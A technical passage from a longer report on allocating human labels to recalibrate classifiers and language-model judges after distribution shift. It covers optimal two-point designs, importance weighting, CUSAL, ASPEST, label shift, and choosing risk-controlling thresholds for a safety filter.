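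A model's confidence in its own choice between two classes never falls below 0.5, which rules out the lower point. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) proves that two points are still enough and that one of them can be at the end of the available range. With a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0, the points are $z=0$ and $z=2.4$, with half the labels at each.

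The choice of map can reverse the ranking of labels. The table uses the pool from the earlier example, with equal numbers of positive and negative $z$ at each distance, a true slope of 1 and a true intercept of 0. Each entry is the number of random labels that would give the same average squared error in the probabilities.

| Where the 100 labels go | Fitting a temperature | Fitting a Platt map |
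|---|---|---|
| $\lvert z\rvert=1$ | 74 | 126 |
| $\lvert z\rvert=2.4$ | 164 | 100 |
| $\lvert z\rvert=5$ | 62 | 11 |
| 65 at $\lvert z\rvert=1$, 35 at $\lvert z\rvert=2.4$ | 105 | 137 |

Labels at 2.4 work very well for fitting a temperature but no better than random labels for fitting a Platt map. In this pool, the mixture in the last row is the best way to divide the labels when fitting a Platt map.

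A wrong guess about the slope can waste more labels than a good design saves. Atkinson and Woods calculated the efficiency of two-point designs when the intercept is zero and the true slope differs from the assumed one. A design with 50% efficiency needs twice as many labels as the best one.

| True slope | Labels at scores 0.04 and 0.96 (best for slope 0.5) | Labels at 0.18 and 0.82 (best for slope 1) | Labels at 0.32 and 0.68 (best for slope 2) |
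|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 42% |
| 1 | 58% | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 100% |

Choosing scores that are too extreme reduces efficiency more than choosing scores that are too moderate, because almost all labels at an extreme score are the same. Dette (2005) handles uncertainty about the parameters by choosing the two-point design with the highest worst-case efficiency over a range of parameter values. For an overconfident model with an intercept near zero and a slope between 0.5 and 1, the efficiency formula gives scores of about 0.11 and 0.89, and the efficiency never falls below 90%. A team can therefore get most of the gain without knowing the slope precisely.

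### Selecting by score and by other features

Choosing labels by score changes how many cases the fit sees at each score, but not how often those cases are correct. Let $r(x)$ be the chance that the rule chooses input $x$, and $m(x)$ the probability that the model is right on it. Among the chosen cases with score $s$, the frequency of correct predictions is

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid S=s,\ \text{chosen})=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,r(X)\,m(X)\mid S=s\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,r(X)\mid S=s\,]}.$$

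If $r$ depends only on the score, it cancels, leaving $\mathbb{E}[m(X)\mid S=s]=\eta(s)$, the frequency the map has to learn. A map with the right shape can then be fitted without weights.

The cancellation fails when the rule uses anything else related to correctness, such as disagreement between models or how unusual an input looks. In the earlier example of two patient groups that share a score of 0.8, the group with the lower accuracy makes up most of the target, so the true frequency is 0.72. If a rule labels equal numbers from both groups, perhaps to cover the data evenly, the frequency among the labeled cases is 0.80, and the score stays uncorrected even with more labels.

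Weighting each chosen case by the inverse of its selection probability returns the estimate to 0.72. If the selection rule adapts as labels arrive, the levelled weights from active testing serve the same purpose. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, as it does with source labels. Selecting cases on other features is more useful when the map includes those features, for example by giving each group its own intercept.

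### When the map has the wrong shape

Score-only selection can still give a misleading fit if no map in the chosen family matches $\eta(s)$. The fit is then a compromise weighted towards the scores with the most labels. In the three-band example, the high band needs a temperature of 1.18 and the middle band 1.58. If the team treats the model's scores as true probabilities, the information formula gives 0.35 for the high band, 0.38 for the middle band and 0.04 for the low band, so every label goes to the middle band. The table shows the result with unlimited labels. Without correction, the ECE is 0.044.

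| Source of the labels | Fitted temperature | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.25 | 0.024 |
| Middle band only | 1.58 | 0.041 |
| Half high, half middle, unweighted | 1.33 | 0.028 |
| Half high, half middle, weighted | 1.24 | 0.024 |

The design that looks best removes almost none of the error, because it fits a fifth of the pool perfectly but overcorrects the high band, which contains 70% of the pool. The weights in the last row are each band's share of the pool divided by its share of the labels, $0.7/0.5=1.4$ and $0.2/0.5=0.4$. With these weights, the fit is close to the one from random labels. Weighting can't fix the middle-band design, which has no labels from the high band to weight.

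Afrin and Shihab tested importance weighting on an extreme case of the same problem, a strong covariate shift. They made the judge right 75% of the time below its median score and 25% above it, then drew mostly high scores for the source and mostly low scores for the target. Their Platt maps could not have a negative slope, so the best map was a constant equal to the average accuracy in the data used to fit it. The source average was far too low for the target, which is why weighting improved the Brier score so much. A designed sample differs from the pool as this source differed from its target.

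A two-point design can't reveal that a Platt map has the wrong shape, because the map has two parameters and can fit any two accuracies exactly. Atkinson and Woods note that designs with the minimum number of points provide no way to check the model. In the three-band example, the Platt map that fits the high and middle bands exactly is off by 0.08 in the low band. Detecting that gap at two standard errors would take about 150 labels in the low band, so a few labels at a third score can reveal only a large misfit.

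### A two-stage procedure

Designing the sample requires the slope and intercept that the sample is supposed to estimate. As *Optimal one and two-stage designs for the logistic regression model* (1995) remarks, anyone who knew them would have no need for the experiment. Atkinson and Woods describe the sequential solution, which starts from a guess, takes a few observations, re-estimates the parameters and repeats. For recalibration under shift, a random sample of the target is a safer start than a guess from the source:

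1. Draw two random samples from the target pool and label both. One is the pilot, and the other stays out of all fitting so that it can serve as a check.
2. Fit the map to the pilot, with a penalty that pulls the slope towards 1, and find the range of slopes that the pilot makes plausible.
3. Use the fitted map to choose scores for the remaining labels. For a temperature, these are scores with a corrected probability near 0.92. For a Platt map, the corrected probabilities should be near 0.18 and 0.82, or 0.50 and 0.92 if confidence can't fall below 0.5. If the range of slopes is wide, choose less extreme scores.
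4. Put some labels at other scores, in proportion to the pool, so that a badly wrong shape can show.
5. Within each chosen range of scores, draw cases at random. Label them in batches and refit after each batch.
6. Fit the final map to the pilot and the chosen labels together. If the shape is in doubt, weight each band of scores by its share of the pool.
7. Compare the Brier score or log loss of the old and new probabilities on the check sample.

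Choosing some of the labels at random reduces the gain. In the pool with a third of its cases at each distance, 100 labels at the best score, $|z|=2.4$, are worth 164 random labels for fitting a temperature. If 50 of the 100 are a random pilot, they are worth 132. If the team holds out 25, uses 25 for the pilot and places 50 at the best score, the 75 labels used for fitting are worth 107 random ones. These figures assume that the pilot finds the best score.

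The check needs random labels because a sample designed for fitting represents the pool badly. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on estimates of overall accuracy in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a large set of multiple-choice questions by its stated confidence and drew random cases within each group. With 200 labels, the RMS error of the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.46 when groups got labels in proportion to their size. Both estimates weighted the groups correctly, but equal allocation gave the large groups too few labels.

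A small check sample can catch only serious failures. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to predictions that are right 80% of the time, and the new map corrects them to 0.80. The expected Brier score improves by 0.036, but with 50 held-out labels the standard error of that difference is 0.022. A smaller improvement, or an equally small harm, would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

A limited search found no experiment that compares chosen with random labels for fitting a post-hoc recalibration map under distribution shift. The case for choosing labels therefore rests on the theory of logistic regression, which is well established but assumes that the map has the right shape. In the closest experiment on real shifts, Afrin and Shihab drew their 16 target labels at random. A direct test would fit the same map with chosen and with random labels, using the same candidate pool and number of labels,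 and score both fits on a separate set of random target labels.

### Choosing labels for language-model judges

Language-model judges often write their confidence as a number, which affects which labels are useful. Afrin and Shihab gave malformed answers a neutral score of 0.5, and these made up up to 21% of one judge's answers. Labeling them adds nothing to a temperature fit, so selecting by score would avoid wasting labels on them, although those labels would still help to estimate a Platt intercept.

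Judges also write round numbers, including 0 and 1, whose log-odds are infinite. Afrin and Shihab replaced a score of 1 with 0.999999, which has log-odds of 13.8. If a judge is right in 80% of the cases it scores 1, the temperature that corrects those cases is 10.0, which turns a score of 0.9 into 0.55. If 1 is replaced with 0.999 instead, the temperature is 5.0 and 0.9 becomes 0.61. So if all the labels are for cases with the top score, the fitted temperature depends on the arbitrary value that replaces 1. Since a judge may use only a few different scores, spreading the labels over the common ones protects against this better than computing a precise optimum.

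Labels can also calibrate a panel of judges. Li combined between 38 and 174 judges on four benchmarks and recalibrated the combined probability $p$ with $\sigma(a\log p+b\log(1-p)+c)$, which becomes Platt scaling when $b=-a$. On RewardBench, a set of paired answers, the full panel reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300. Li drew the labels at random from the same data as the test cases, so the experiment did not involve choosing labels or a distribution shift.

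Li's low losses also suggest that the label counts may not carry over to more varied data. The final log loss on RewardBench was 0.006. Every wrong decision adds at least $\log 2=0.69$ to the total, so fewer than 0.9% of the decisions can have been wrong after calibration. Before calibration, the panel was wrong on 6.4% of the pairs. An increasing map on a single score can raise accuracy that much only by moving a badly placed decision threshold, for example when nearly all the true labels are the same.

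If a judge only accepts or rejects answers, the correction depends on two rates, the share $s$ of correct answers that it accepts and the share $\alpha$ of wrong answers that it accepts. When it accepts a share $q$ of all answers, Choi and colleagues estimate the true accuracy as

$$\theta=\frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}.$$

They show that the human labels should cover correct and wrong answers in the ratio $\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)}:(1-\theta)\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$. With $\theta=0.8$, $s=0.95$ and $\alpha=0.3$, about a third of the labels should fall on wrong answers, which make up only a fifth of the pool. No rule can select the wrong answers directly, because identifying them takes the same human labels. Even when Choi and colleagues did not count the labels needed to find wrong answers, calibrating a judge took fewer human labels than checking random answers directly in only 6 of 56 pairings of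 a judge with another model on the text questions. On a second set of questions that included images, calibration did not take fewer labels in any pairing.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem for judges that compare two answers. It ranks models by human preference, using many comparisons by language models and a few by people. It removes each judge's bias towards the answer shown first, extracts the ranking scores $\mu_i$ that the judges share, and adjusts those scores with the human comparisons. It adaptively sets the weight given to the language models by approximating how well each weight predicts a left-out human comparison. It does not choose which comparisons people make, which Cai and colleagues leave to future work.

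In their theory, if people's preferences differ from the shared scores $\mu$ only in scale, a fit with $n$ human comparisons has an expected excess log loss of about $1/(2n)$. Estimating the scores of all $N$ models from human data alone gives $(N-1)/(2n)$, which is 19 times as much for 20 models. If errors in the shared scores add 0.01 to the log loss, using them for 20 models is better only up to about 900 comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on 20 models, the human-only fit failed to give finite scores in some splits with fewer than 800 comparisons, while the combined method ranked the models well with far fewer.

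Cai and colleagues did not design the human comparisons, but their simplest model could be used to do so. It gives the probability that people prefer model $i$ to model $j$ as $\sigma(c(\mu_i-\mu_j))$, which is a temperature map with $z=\mu_i-\mu_j$. The most informative comparisons for estimating the scale $c$ are therefore those in which people would choose the better model about 92% of the time, and near-ties are the least informative. But if people and language models rank the models differently, the difference may appear in the near-ties, so some comparisons should still be chosen at random.

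### Disputed labels

When experts disagree, a team has to decide what the map should predict and how many experts to ask about each case. Suppose that it should predict the chance that a randomly chosen expert agrees with the model. For a case $x$, let $\pi_x$ be that chance. At a given score, the variance of a single answer splits into disagreement within cases, $W=\mathbb{E}[\pi_x(1-\pi_x)]$, and variation between cases, $B=\mathrm{Var}(\pi_x)$. If $n$ answers cover $n/k$ random cases with $k$ experts each, the variance of their average is

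$$\frac{kB+W}{n}.$$

For a fixed number of answers, the variance is smallest when $k=1$, so each answer should come from a new case unless reading a new case costs much more than asking another expert about an old one. For example, suppose that at a score of 0.8, all experts agree with the model on half of the cases and 60% of them agree on the other half. The variance is then $W=0.12$ within cases and $B=0.04$ between cases, and asking five experts about each of 20 cases gives twice the variance of asking one expert about each of 100.

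Majority votes also introduce a bias. In the same example, 80% of individual answers support the model, but a majority of five experts supports it on 84% of the cases, and this figure approaches 100% with very large panels. A map fitted to majority votes would therefore be overconfident about individual experts' answers, as Dogah found with images and sentence pairs. Fitting to the full spread of answers instead raised the temperature by a factor of about 1.3 for images and 2.2 to 3.5 for language.

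Disagreement may not explain the whole difference. Dogah fitted the majority-label temperature by log loss on an ordinary validation set, but fitted the temperature for the spread of answers by Brier score on half of the disputed test collection. In five of the six language configurations, the temperature fitted to the spread also gave a lower ECE against the majority labels. This would not be expected if the majority-label temperature's only fault were that it ignored minority answers. Part of the benefit probably came from fitting on target data.

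*ActiveLab* (2023) describes a system that chooses which cases to label or relabel and retrains the classifier. Before each round of selection, the system fits a temperature by minimizing log loss against the proportions of annotators who chose each class. The paper reports that this step improved several selection methods.

A different approach estimates the spread of expert answers separately for each case and sends experts the cases where the estimate is poor. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates expert disagreement, which more labels can't remove, from the judge's ignorance of what the experts think, which they can. The judge first predicts a distribution $\hat q_x$ over the possible answers. A regression on existing labels then estimates how many real labels that prediction is worth, $\lambda_x$. If experts have already given $n_x$ answers,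 with counts $c_x$, the updated estimate is

$$m_x=\frac{\lambda_x\hat q_x+c_x}{\lambda_x+n_x}.$$

The entropy of $m_x$, a measure of total uncertainty, is the sum of expected disagreement and remaining ignorance. Under squared error, one more label is worth

$$\Delta_x=\frac{1-\sum_j m_{x,j}^2}{(\lambda_x+n_x+1)^2}.$$

Suppose the judge's prediction counts as much as five expert labels. One case has 20 expert labels, and its estimate is split evenly between two classes. Another has no expert labels, and the judge predicts 80% to 20%. Total uncertainty is higher for the first case, but a new label on the second is worth 12 times as much because its estimate is based on much less evidence.

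Lail tested whether the two parts separate by describing 500 weighted three-sided dice to one judge model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in terms that ranged from uninformative to precise. The estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error of the estimates and only 0.08 with the true randomness of the dice. The judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when the description was precise and the judge was almost exactly right.

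The test on human answers used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, with zero to ten of the answers revealed in advance. Lail sent a tenth of the pairs for more labels and measured how much the error fell, where the error is the sum of the absolute differences between estimated and observed answer shares.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
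| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Highest label value $\Delta_x$ | 12.7 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

In the exploratory comparison highlighted in the abstract, ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty. In Lail's planned comparison, which used $\Delta_x$, the advantage was 4.5, with an interval from −2.2 to 9.4. Choosing the cases with the fewest labels did about as well as the full method, because the judge was about equally reliable on every pair and little varied except the number of labels. The results are good evidence against choosing cases by total uncertainty, which did no better than chance, but they don't yet show that estimating the judge's ignorance improves on choosing the cases with the fewest labels.

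## Dividing labels between retraining and recalibration

A strictly increasing recalibration map changes the probabilities but not the order of the scores. If a shift has left a model unable to separate its correct predictions from its wrong ones, the best such map gives nearly every case the same probability. To do better, the team has to retrain the model on some of the new labels.

Retraining changes the scores, so the old calibration map no longer fits. Suppose a model is right in 80% of the cases it scores at 0.95. A temperature of 2.12 corrects this by turning 0.95 into 0.80. If retraining raises the accuracy at that score to 90%, the old temperature still produces 0.80, which is now underconfident by 0.10, and the correct temperature is 1.34.

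The training labels can't be used to measure the model's error after retraining, because a network can fit a few hundred training cases perfectly. It is then right on all of them, so any confidence below 1 looks like underconfidence. A temperature fitted to these cases goes towards zero and pushes every confidence towards 1. The same thing happens when a team treats the model's own predictions as labels.

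### Choosing training cases by their calibration error

*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* proposes a rule, CUSAL, that spends training labels on the cases where the model seems worst calibrated. The network gives each case $x$ a vector $h(x)$ of class probabilities, and each label $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the network on all the labels bought so far.
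2. For every unlabelled case, estimate the true class frequencies by averaging the existing labels, with more weight on cases that have similar scores:

$$\hat\eta(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}k\big(h(x),h(x_i)\big)\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}k\big(h(x),h(x_i)\big)} .$$

3. Compute the estimated error $\hat e(x)=\sum_c|\hat\eta_c(x)-h_c(x)|$ and rank the pool from the largest to the smallest. If two cases tie, the one with lower confidence comes first.
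4. Buy labels for the cases at the top of the ranking and return to the first step.

The kernel $k$ falls towards zero as two score vectors move apart. Suppose a case has a score of 0.9 for one of two classes, and three labelled cases with similar scores have weights of 3, 2 and 1. If only the second belongs to the other class, the estimated frequency of the first class is $4/6=0.67$. The score and the estimated frequency differ by 0.23 for each class, so $\hat e(x)=0.47$.

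The second step uses the same labels that trained the network, which makes the estimate optimistic. Suppose the network assigns a case a confidence of 0.97 but is right on only 70% of such cases, and it has fitted the labels of all training cases with similar scores. The estimated frequency is then 1 and the estimated error is 0.06, although the true error is 0.54. If the network fitted all its training labels this closely, $\hat e(x)$ would always be twice the gap between confidence and 1, and the ranking would be the same as in ordinary uncertainty sampling.

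The published demonstration code moves the rule in the same direction. If no labelled case has similar scores, the code sets the estimated frequency of every class to about zero, so $\hat e(x)$ is 1 regardless of the scores. All such cases tie, apart from rounding, and the rule ranks them by confidence. CUSAL did better than uncertainty sampling in the experiments, so the two rankings must have differed, but it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from estimating calibration error.

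The paper also gives a bound. Let $e(x)$ be the true counterpart of $\hat e(x)$, and let the round end with $n$ labelled and $m$ unlabelled cases. The bound assumes that $e(x)$ never exceeds $L$, that the estimates are unbiased, and that the trained model has an average error of at most $\epsilon$ on the cases it chose. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average error on new data is at most

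$$\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{L^2\log(2/\delta)}{2(m+n)}} .$$

With 60,000 cases, $L=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is only 0.011, so the bound depends almost entirely on $\epsilon$. According to the proof, the chosen cases had the largest errors, so the average error over the rest of the pool can't be higher than $\epsilon$ either. This is true of the model that ranked the cases, but retraining can lower the error on the chosen cases by fitting their labels, while the error on the rest stays the same.

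The assumption of unbiased estimates is also doubtful, since by the paper's own analysis the kernel estimate has a bias that grows with the kernel's width. A narrower kernel reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier. For ten classes and the width used in the experiments, the bound on the squared error contains a factor of about $3\times10^{13}$ divided by the number of labels, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at realistic labeling budgets.

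The experiments compared CUSAL with random choice, uncertainty sampling and several rules that favour varied cases or cases on which random versions of the network disagree. The table gives the results after the last round, averaged over ten runs. The "best other rule" column gives the lowest ECE that any competing rule reached on each dataset.

| Data | Labels (approx.) | ECE, random | ECE, best other rule | ECE, CUSAL | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, CUSAL |
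|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 420 | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 93.2% | 95.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1,020 | 0.200 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 77.9% | 81.9% |
| SVHN | 5,500 | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.081 | 87.6% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,000 | 0.287 | 0.270 | 0.261 | 63.8% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 100,000 | 0.240 | 0.228 | 0.223 | 60.1% | 61.0% |

CUSAL had the lowest ECE on every dataset, but most of its advantage over random selection came from higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every score, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence on Fashion-MNIST was 97.9% with random selection and 98.4% with CUSAL, so the gap narrowed only because accuracy rose. The same holds for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, higher accuracy explains about half of the fall in ECE.

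The remaining error is large, and a single temperature can often remove overconfidence of this kind, as it did for Guo and colleagues' ResNet. In all these tests, the pool and the test cases came from the same distribution, so selection created the only shift.

### Selecting for accuracy in a new domain

Active domain adaptation starts with a model trained on labelled source data and acquires labels for examples from a different target domain. In *Dirichlet-Based Uncertainty Calibration for Active Domain Adaptation*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) observe that standard networks are often confidently wrong on such data, which makes their uncertainty a poor guide to which examples to label. Their network outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class instead of a single set of probabilities. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible vector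 of class probabilities $\rho$ is. Its mean is $\bar\rho_c=\alpha_c/\sum_k\alpha_k$, and larger numbers concentrate it around that mean.

The entropy $H$ of the mean prediction, a measure of total uncertainty, then splits into two parts:

$$H[\bar\rho]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,H[\rho]}_{\text{data uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\big(H[\bar\rho]-\mathbb{E}\,H[\rho]\big)}_{\text{distribution uncertainty}} .$$

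Data uncertainty is high when the classes are hard to tell apart, and distribution uncertainty is high when the network has little training evidence about similar inputs. With two classes, $\alpha=(1,1)$ and $\alpha=(50,50)$ both give a mean prediction of 50% for each class and a total entropy of 0.693. Distribution uncertainty accounts for 0.193 of this entropy in the first case and only 0.005 in the second. Ordinary uncertainty sampling would treat the two cases as equally useful to label.

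To choose $b$ images to label, Xie and colleagues first shortlist the $10b$ with the highest distribution uncertainty, which tend to be typical of the new domain, and then label the $b$ shortlisted images with the highest data uncertainty. They do this for five rounds, labelling 1% of the target images each time. Between rounds, they train on the source labels and all target labels so far, with an extra loss that lowers both uncertainties on the unlabelled target images.

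They tested the method on real changes in image style. The table gives average accuracy on Office-Home. Every row except the first uses labels for 5% of the target images.

| Selection rule | Without the extra loss | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| No target labels | 61.5% | 68.6% |
| Random | 71.1% | 75.0% |
| Highest total entropy | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Two rounds | 74.1% | 78.0% |

With the same training, two-round selection beat random selection by 3.0 percentage points. The gap in the main comparison was 12 points, but the random-selection baseline, which reached 65.8%, also lacked the Dirichlet output and the extra loss, so most of that gap comes from training rather than selection. On a larger set of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, the full method reached 72.9%, compared with 70.8% for the best competitor and 66.1% for random selection.

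Xie and colleagues give limited evidence about calibration, despite the word "calibration" in their paper's title. They plotted a lower ECE on target images for their network than for a standard one, but they had trained both on source data only. During adaptation, the extra loss rewards confidence on unlabelled images whether or not the predictions are right, so a low ECE before adaptation is weak evidence of a low ECE afterwards.

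### Selecting for abstention

A model that can pass doubtful cases to a person needs confidence scores that rank its correct predictions above its mistakes. If the model answers only when its confidence is at least $\tau$, raising $\tau$ usually lowers its coverage, the share of cases it answers, but raises its accuracy on those cases. In *ASPEST*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) choose which cases to label so that both the classifier and this ranking improve after a shift.

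They argue that the usual selection rules each serve only one of the two goals. Labels near the current boundary between classes raise accuracy, but the model can stay confident about mistakes far from the boundary. Labels spread evenly over the data avoid this overconfidence but leave accuracy low. ASPEST keeps boundary selection and counters the overconfidence during training:

1. Fine-tune five copies of the source model in different random orders, and average the class probabilities from snapshots taken along the way.
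2. Label the target cases with the smallest gap between the two highest average probabilities.
3. Fine-tune all five copies on the target labels and the source data together, and compute a new average.
4. Take unlabelled cases with an average confidence of at least 0.9 but below 1, and train on a random subset of them, with the averaged probabilities as targets.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until ten rounds are complete.

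The fourth step trains on the average probability itself, so an average of 0.92 does not push the model towards 1. Ordinary pseudo-labelling would, because it turns 0.92 into a certain label.

The hardest test moved a digit classifier from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. Its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 24.7%, so even a perfect abstention rule could have answered only 27.4% of the cases at 90% accuracy. The classifier's actual coverage at that accuracy was about 0.1%. With 1,000 target labels, ASPEST reached 89.2% accuracy on all cases and could answer 94.9% of them at 90% accuracy. Ordinary boundary selection with the same number of labels reached 82.3%.

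Chen and colleagues' main measure is the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. The table lists this average as a percentage, with 500 target labels. In the DomainNet test, the data shift from photographs to clip art. Amazon Review contains product reviews, and Otto is tabular data.

| Method | DomainNet | Amazon Review | Otto |
|---|---|---|---|
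| One model, random labels | 63.3 | 72.7 | 84.5 |
| One model, boundary labels | 64.4 | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Five models, random labels | 67.6 | 76.2 | 86.8 |
| Five models, boundary labels | 68.9 | 76.2 | 87.9 |
| ASPEST | 71.6 | 77.7 | 88.3 |

On all three datasets, replacing one model with five helped more than replacing random labels with boundary labels. With five models, boundary selection gained about one point on two datasets and nothing on the reviews. The last row also benefits from the snapshots and from training on unlabelled cases. With 100 labels on the house numbers, adding both to boundary selection with five models raised the area from 78.6 to 88.8.

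Chen and colleagues leave the labelled cases out of the evaluation, so selection also changes the test set. A rule that labels the hardest cases leaves easier ones for the test. On the house numbers, removing 1,000 of about 26,000 cases could raise accuracy by at most about four points. This can't explain most of the result, but it could matter when the differences between rules are small.

The area under this curve depends only on the order of the confidences. A model could assign 0.99 to every wrong answer and 0.999 to every right one and still have a perfect curve. ASPEST's results are therefore good evidence of better ranking under real shift, but the model's probabilities may still need recalibration.

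### When the pool has the wrong class proportions

So far the pool has come from the target, but a team sometimes has to label data from another source. *Active Learning under Label Shift* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of training a bird classifier for New York on images from the internet. Each species looks the same in both settings but occurs at a different rate. Importance weights for each class can correct the proportions, but they become large when a class is common in the target and rare in the pool.

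Suppose that 5% of the pool and 80% of the target belong to class B. Each labelled B case gets a weight of $0.8/0.05=16$, and 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of 78. Zhao and colleagues first subsample the pool so that the classes are about equally common, then weight the chosen cases to match the target's class proportions. Subsampling wastes no labels because the discarded cases are unlabelled. The weight for class B falls to 1.6, and the effective sample size rises to 735.

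The subsampling has to use predicted classes because the true classes of the unlabelled cases are unknown. Zhao and colleagues prove an error bound in which one term grows with the part of the shift left to the weights and falls as labels are added. Another term grows with the part corrected by subsampling and with the classifier's error rate, and more labels don't remove it. They recommend subsampling to equal class proportions, and they report that a version combined with uncertainty sampling improved label efficiency by up to 60% on image collections, including one of bird photographs.

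The error from using predicted classes matters even more for calibration. Suppose the classifier recognises 80% of B cases and mistakes 5% of the others for B. If half the sample comes from each predicted class, only 23% of it is truly B. The team can correct this by adjusting the class weights once the labels arrive, but the sample is also unrepresentative within each class. In the sample, the classifier recognises 98% of B cases instead of 80%, and mistakes 35% of the others for B instead of 5%. A recalibration map fitted with class weights alone would reflect these distorted rates. Weighting each case by the inverse of the rate at which its predicted class was sampled removes the distortion, but brings back some large weights.

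### Whether to retrain

The four methods pursue different goals, and a good result on one measure need not carry over to the others.

| Method | Where the labels go | Goal | Shift in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSAL | Highest estimated calibration error | Calibration and accuracy | None except from selection |
| Two-round selection | Unfamiliar, then ambiguous images | Accuracy | New image style |
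| ASPEST | Smallest gap between the top two classes | Accuracy and coverage when abstaining | New image style, text or tabular data |
| Subsampling and weighting | Predicted classes in equal numbers | Accuracy on the target's classes | New class proportions |

None of these experiments gives a model's calibration error after it has adapted to a new domain using chosen labels. The choice between retraining and recalibrating therefore has to be based on what each can fix. Recalibration can remove the part of the Brier score that comes from miscalibration, but it can't reduce the part that depends on how well the scores separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

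If the shift has preserved the ranking, recalibration alone is usually the better use of a small number of labels. Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, and Afrin and Shihab found useful temperatures with 16 target labels. Retraining on so few labels is risky, and even with hundreds or thousands it can worsen calibration, as it did for Iqbal and colleagues' classifiers on tasks with many classes. Recalibration also leaves the predictions themselves unchanged, which matters if people or other systems already rely on them.

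The digit classifier was in the opposite situation. It had 24.7% accuracy and almost no coverage at 90% accuracy, so even a perfect recalibration map would mostly have produced low probabilities, which might have been calibrated but would have been of little use. Retraining on 1,000 labels turned it into a working classifier.

A random sample of target labels can help distinguish these situations. If the model is correct on 80 of 100 labeled examples, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.05. That is precise enough to show that the ranking is much better than chance, but not to detect a modest decline. The team should also check overall accuracy, because a model can rank its answers well and still be wrong too often for the task.

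### Holding back labels for the final map

If the team retrains, it should set aside a random sample of target labels before active selection begins. It can use the same sample it used to test the ranking, provided that no label in it has entered training. These labels remain useful when the model changes because the team can run each new version on the same cases and fit a new temperature to the new scores. But the team must not use them to choose training settings, decide when to stop or rank cases for labelling, since the final model would then partly reflect them.

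The Office-Home domains contain about 3,900 images on average, so Xie and colleagues' labeling budget of 5% is about 190 labels. A rough interpolation between the accuracies they measured at different budgets suggests that holding back 50 of the labels for recalibration would lower accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points at a budget of 5%, but only 0.8 points at 15%. Fitting a temperature does not require more labels as the training set grows, so it makes more sense to hold back a fixed number of labels than a fixed fraction.

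The benefit of using labels for recalibration depends on how overconfident the retrained model is. With 50 random labels, the sampling error of a fitted temperature changes the probabilities by roughly 0.05 when the model is right about 80% of the time, and by 0.03 when it is right 96% of the time. Correcting an ECE of 0.165, as on Fashion-MNIST, is clearly worth 50 labels. On MNIST, where CUSAL left an ECE of 0.030, the correction would add about as much error as it removed.

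*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* includes the only direct test of holding back labels for recalibration, and the results were unfavorable. On MNIST, a version of uncertainty sampling that trained on 80% of its labels and used the other 20% to fit a temperature had worse accuracy and ECE than CUSAL, the paper's own method. The two methods also used different selection rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of holding back labels. Even after ten rounds, the temperature was fitted to only about 24 labels, nearly all of them for cases on which earlier versions of the network had been uncertain. A random hold-out from the pool would have been a fairer test, particularly on a dataset where the network was more overconfident.

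When the budget is too small to set labels aside for recalibration, the team can use cross-fitting. It divides the labels into, say, five parts and trains five models, each leaving out a different part. Each model then scores the cases it did not train on, and the team fits one temperature to all these scores, with weights if the cases were not chosen at random. Because this temperature is fitted to models trained on four fifths of the labels, it may not suit a final model trained on all of them or an average of the five models' predictions, either of which may have a different level of confidence. The team still needs a few random labels to check the result.

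## Choosing labels to set thresholds with a guarantee

Some users need a firm limit on a system's failure rate more than they need accurate probabilities. For example, a chatbot operator might use a safety classifier that gives each response a harm score between 0 and 1, and block responses that score above a cutoff. The operator wants at most 2% of all responses to be both harmful and released. Recalibrated scores would give an estimate of that share, but a temperature fitted to 50 random labels typically leaves errors of 0.03 to 0.05 in the probabilities, which is more than the limit. A strictly increasing recalibration map also keeps the responses in the same order, so it doesn't change which sets of responses a cutoff can block. The operator can instead use the labels directly to find a cutoff that meets the limit.

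### The risk target

Let $\beta$ be the strictness of the filter, which blocks every response with a score of at least $1-\beta$. At $\beta=1$ it blocks everything. The loss $\ell(X,Y,\beta)$ is 1 if the response is harmful and the filter releases it, and 0 otherwise. The risk is the average loss, $\rho(\beta)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(X,Y,\beta)]$. A stricter filter has a lower risk but blocks more harmless responses, so the best choice is the least strict filter that meets the limit $\theta$:

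$$\beta^*=\min\{\beta:\rho(\beta)\le\theta\}.$$

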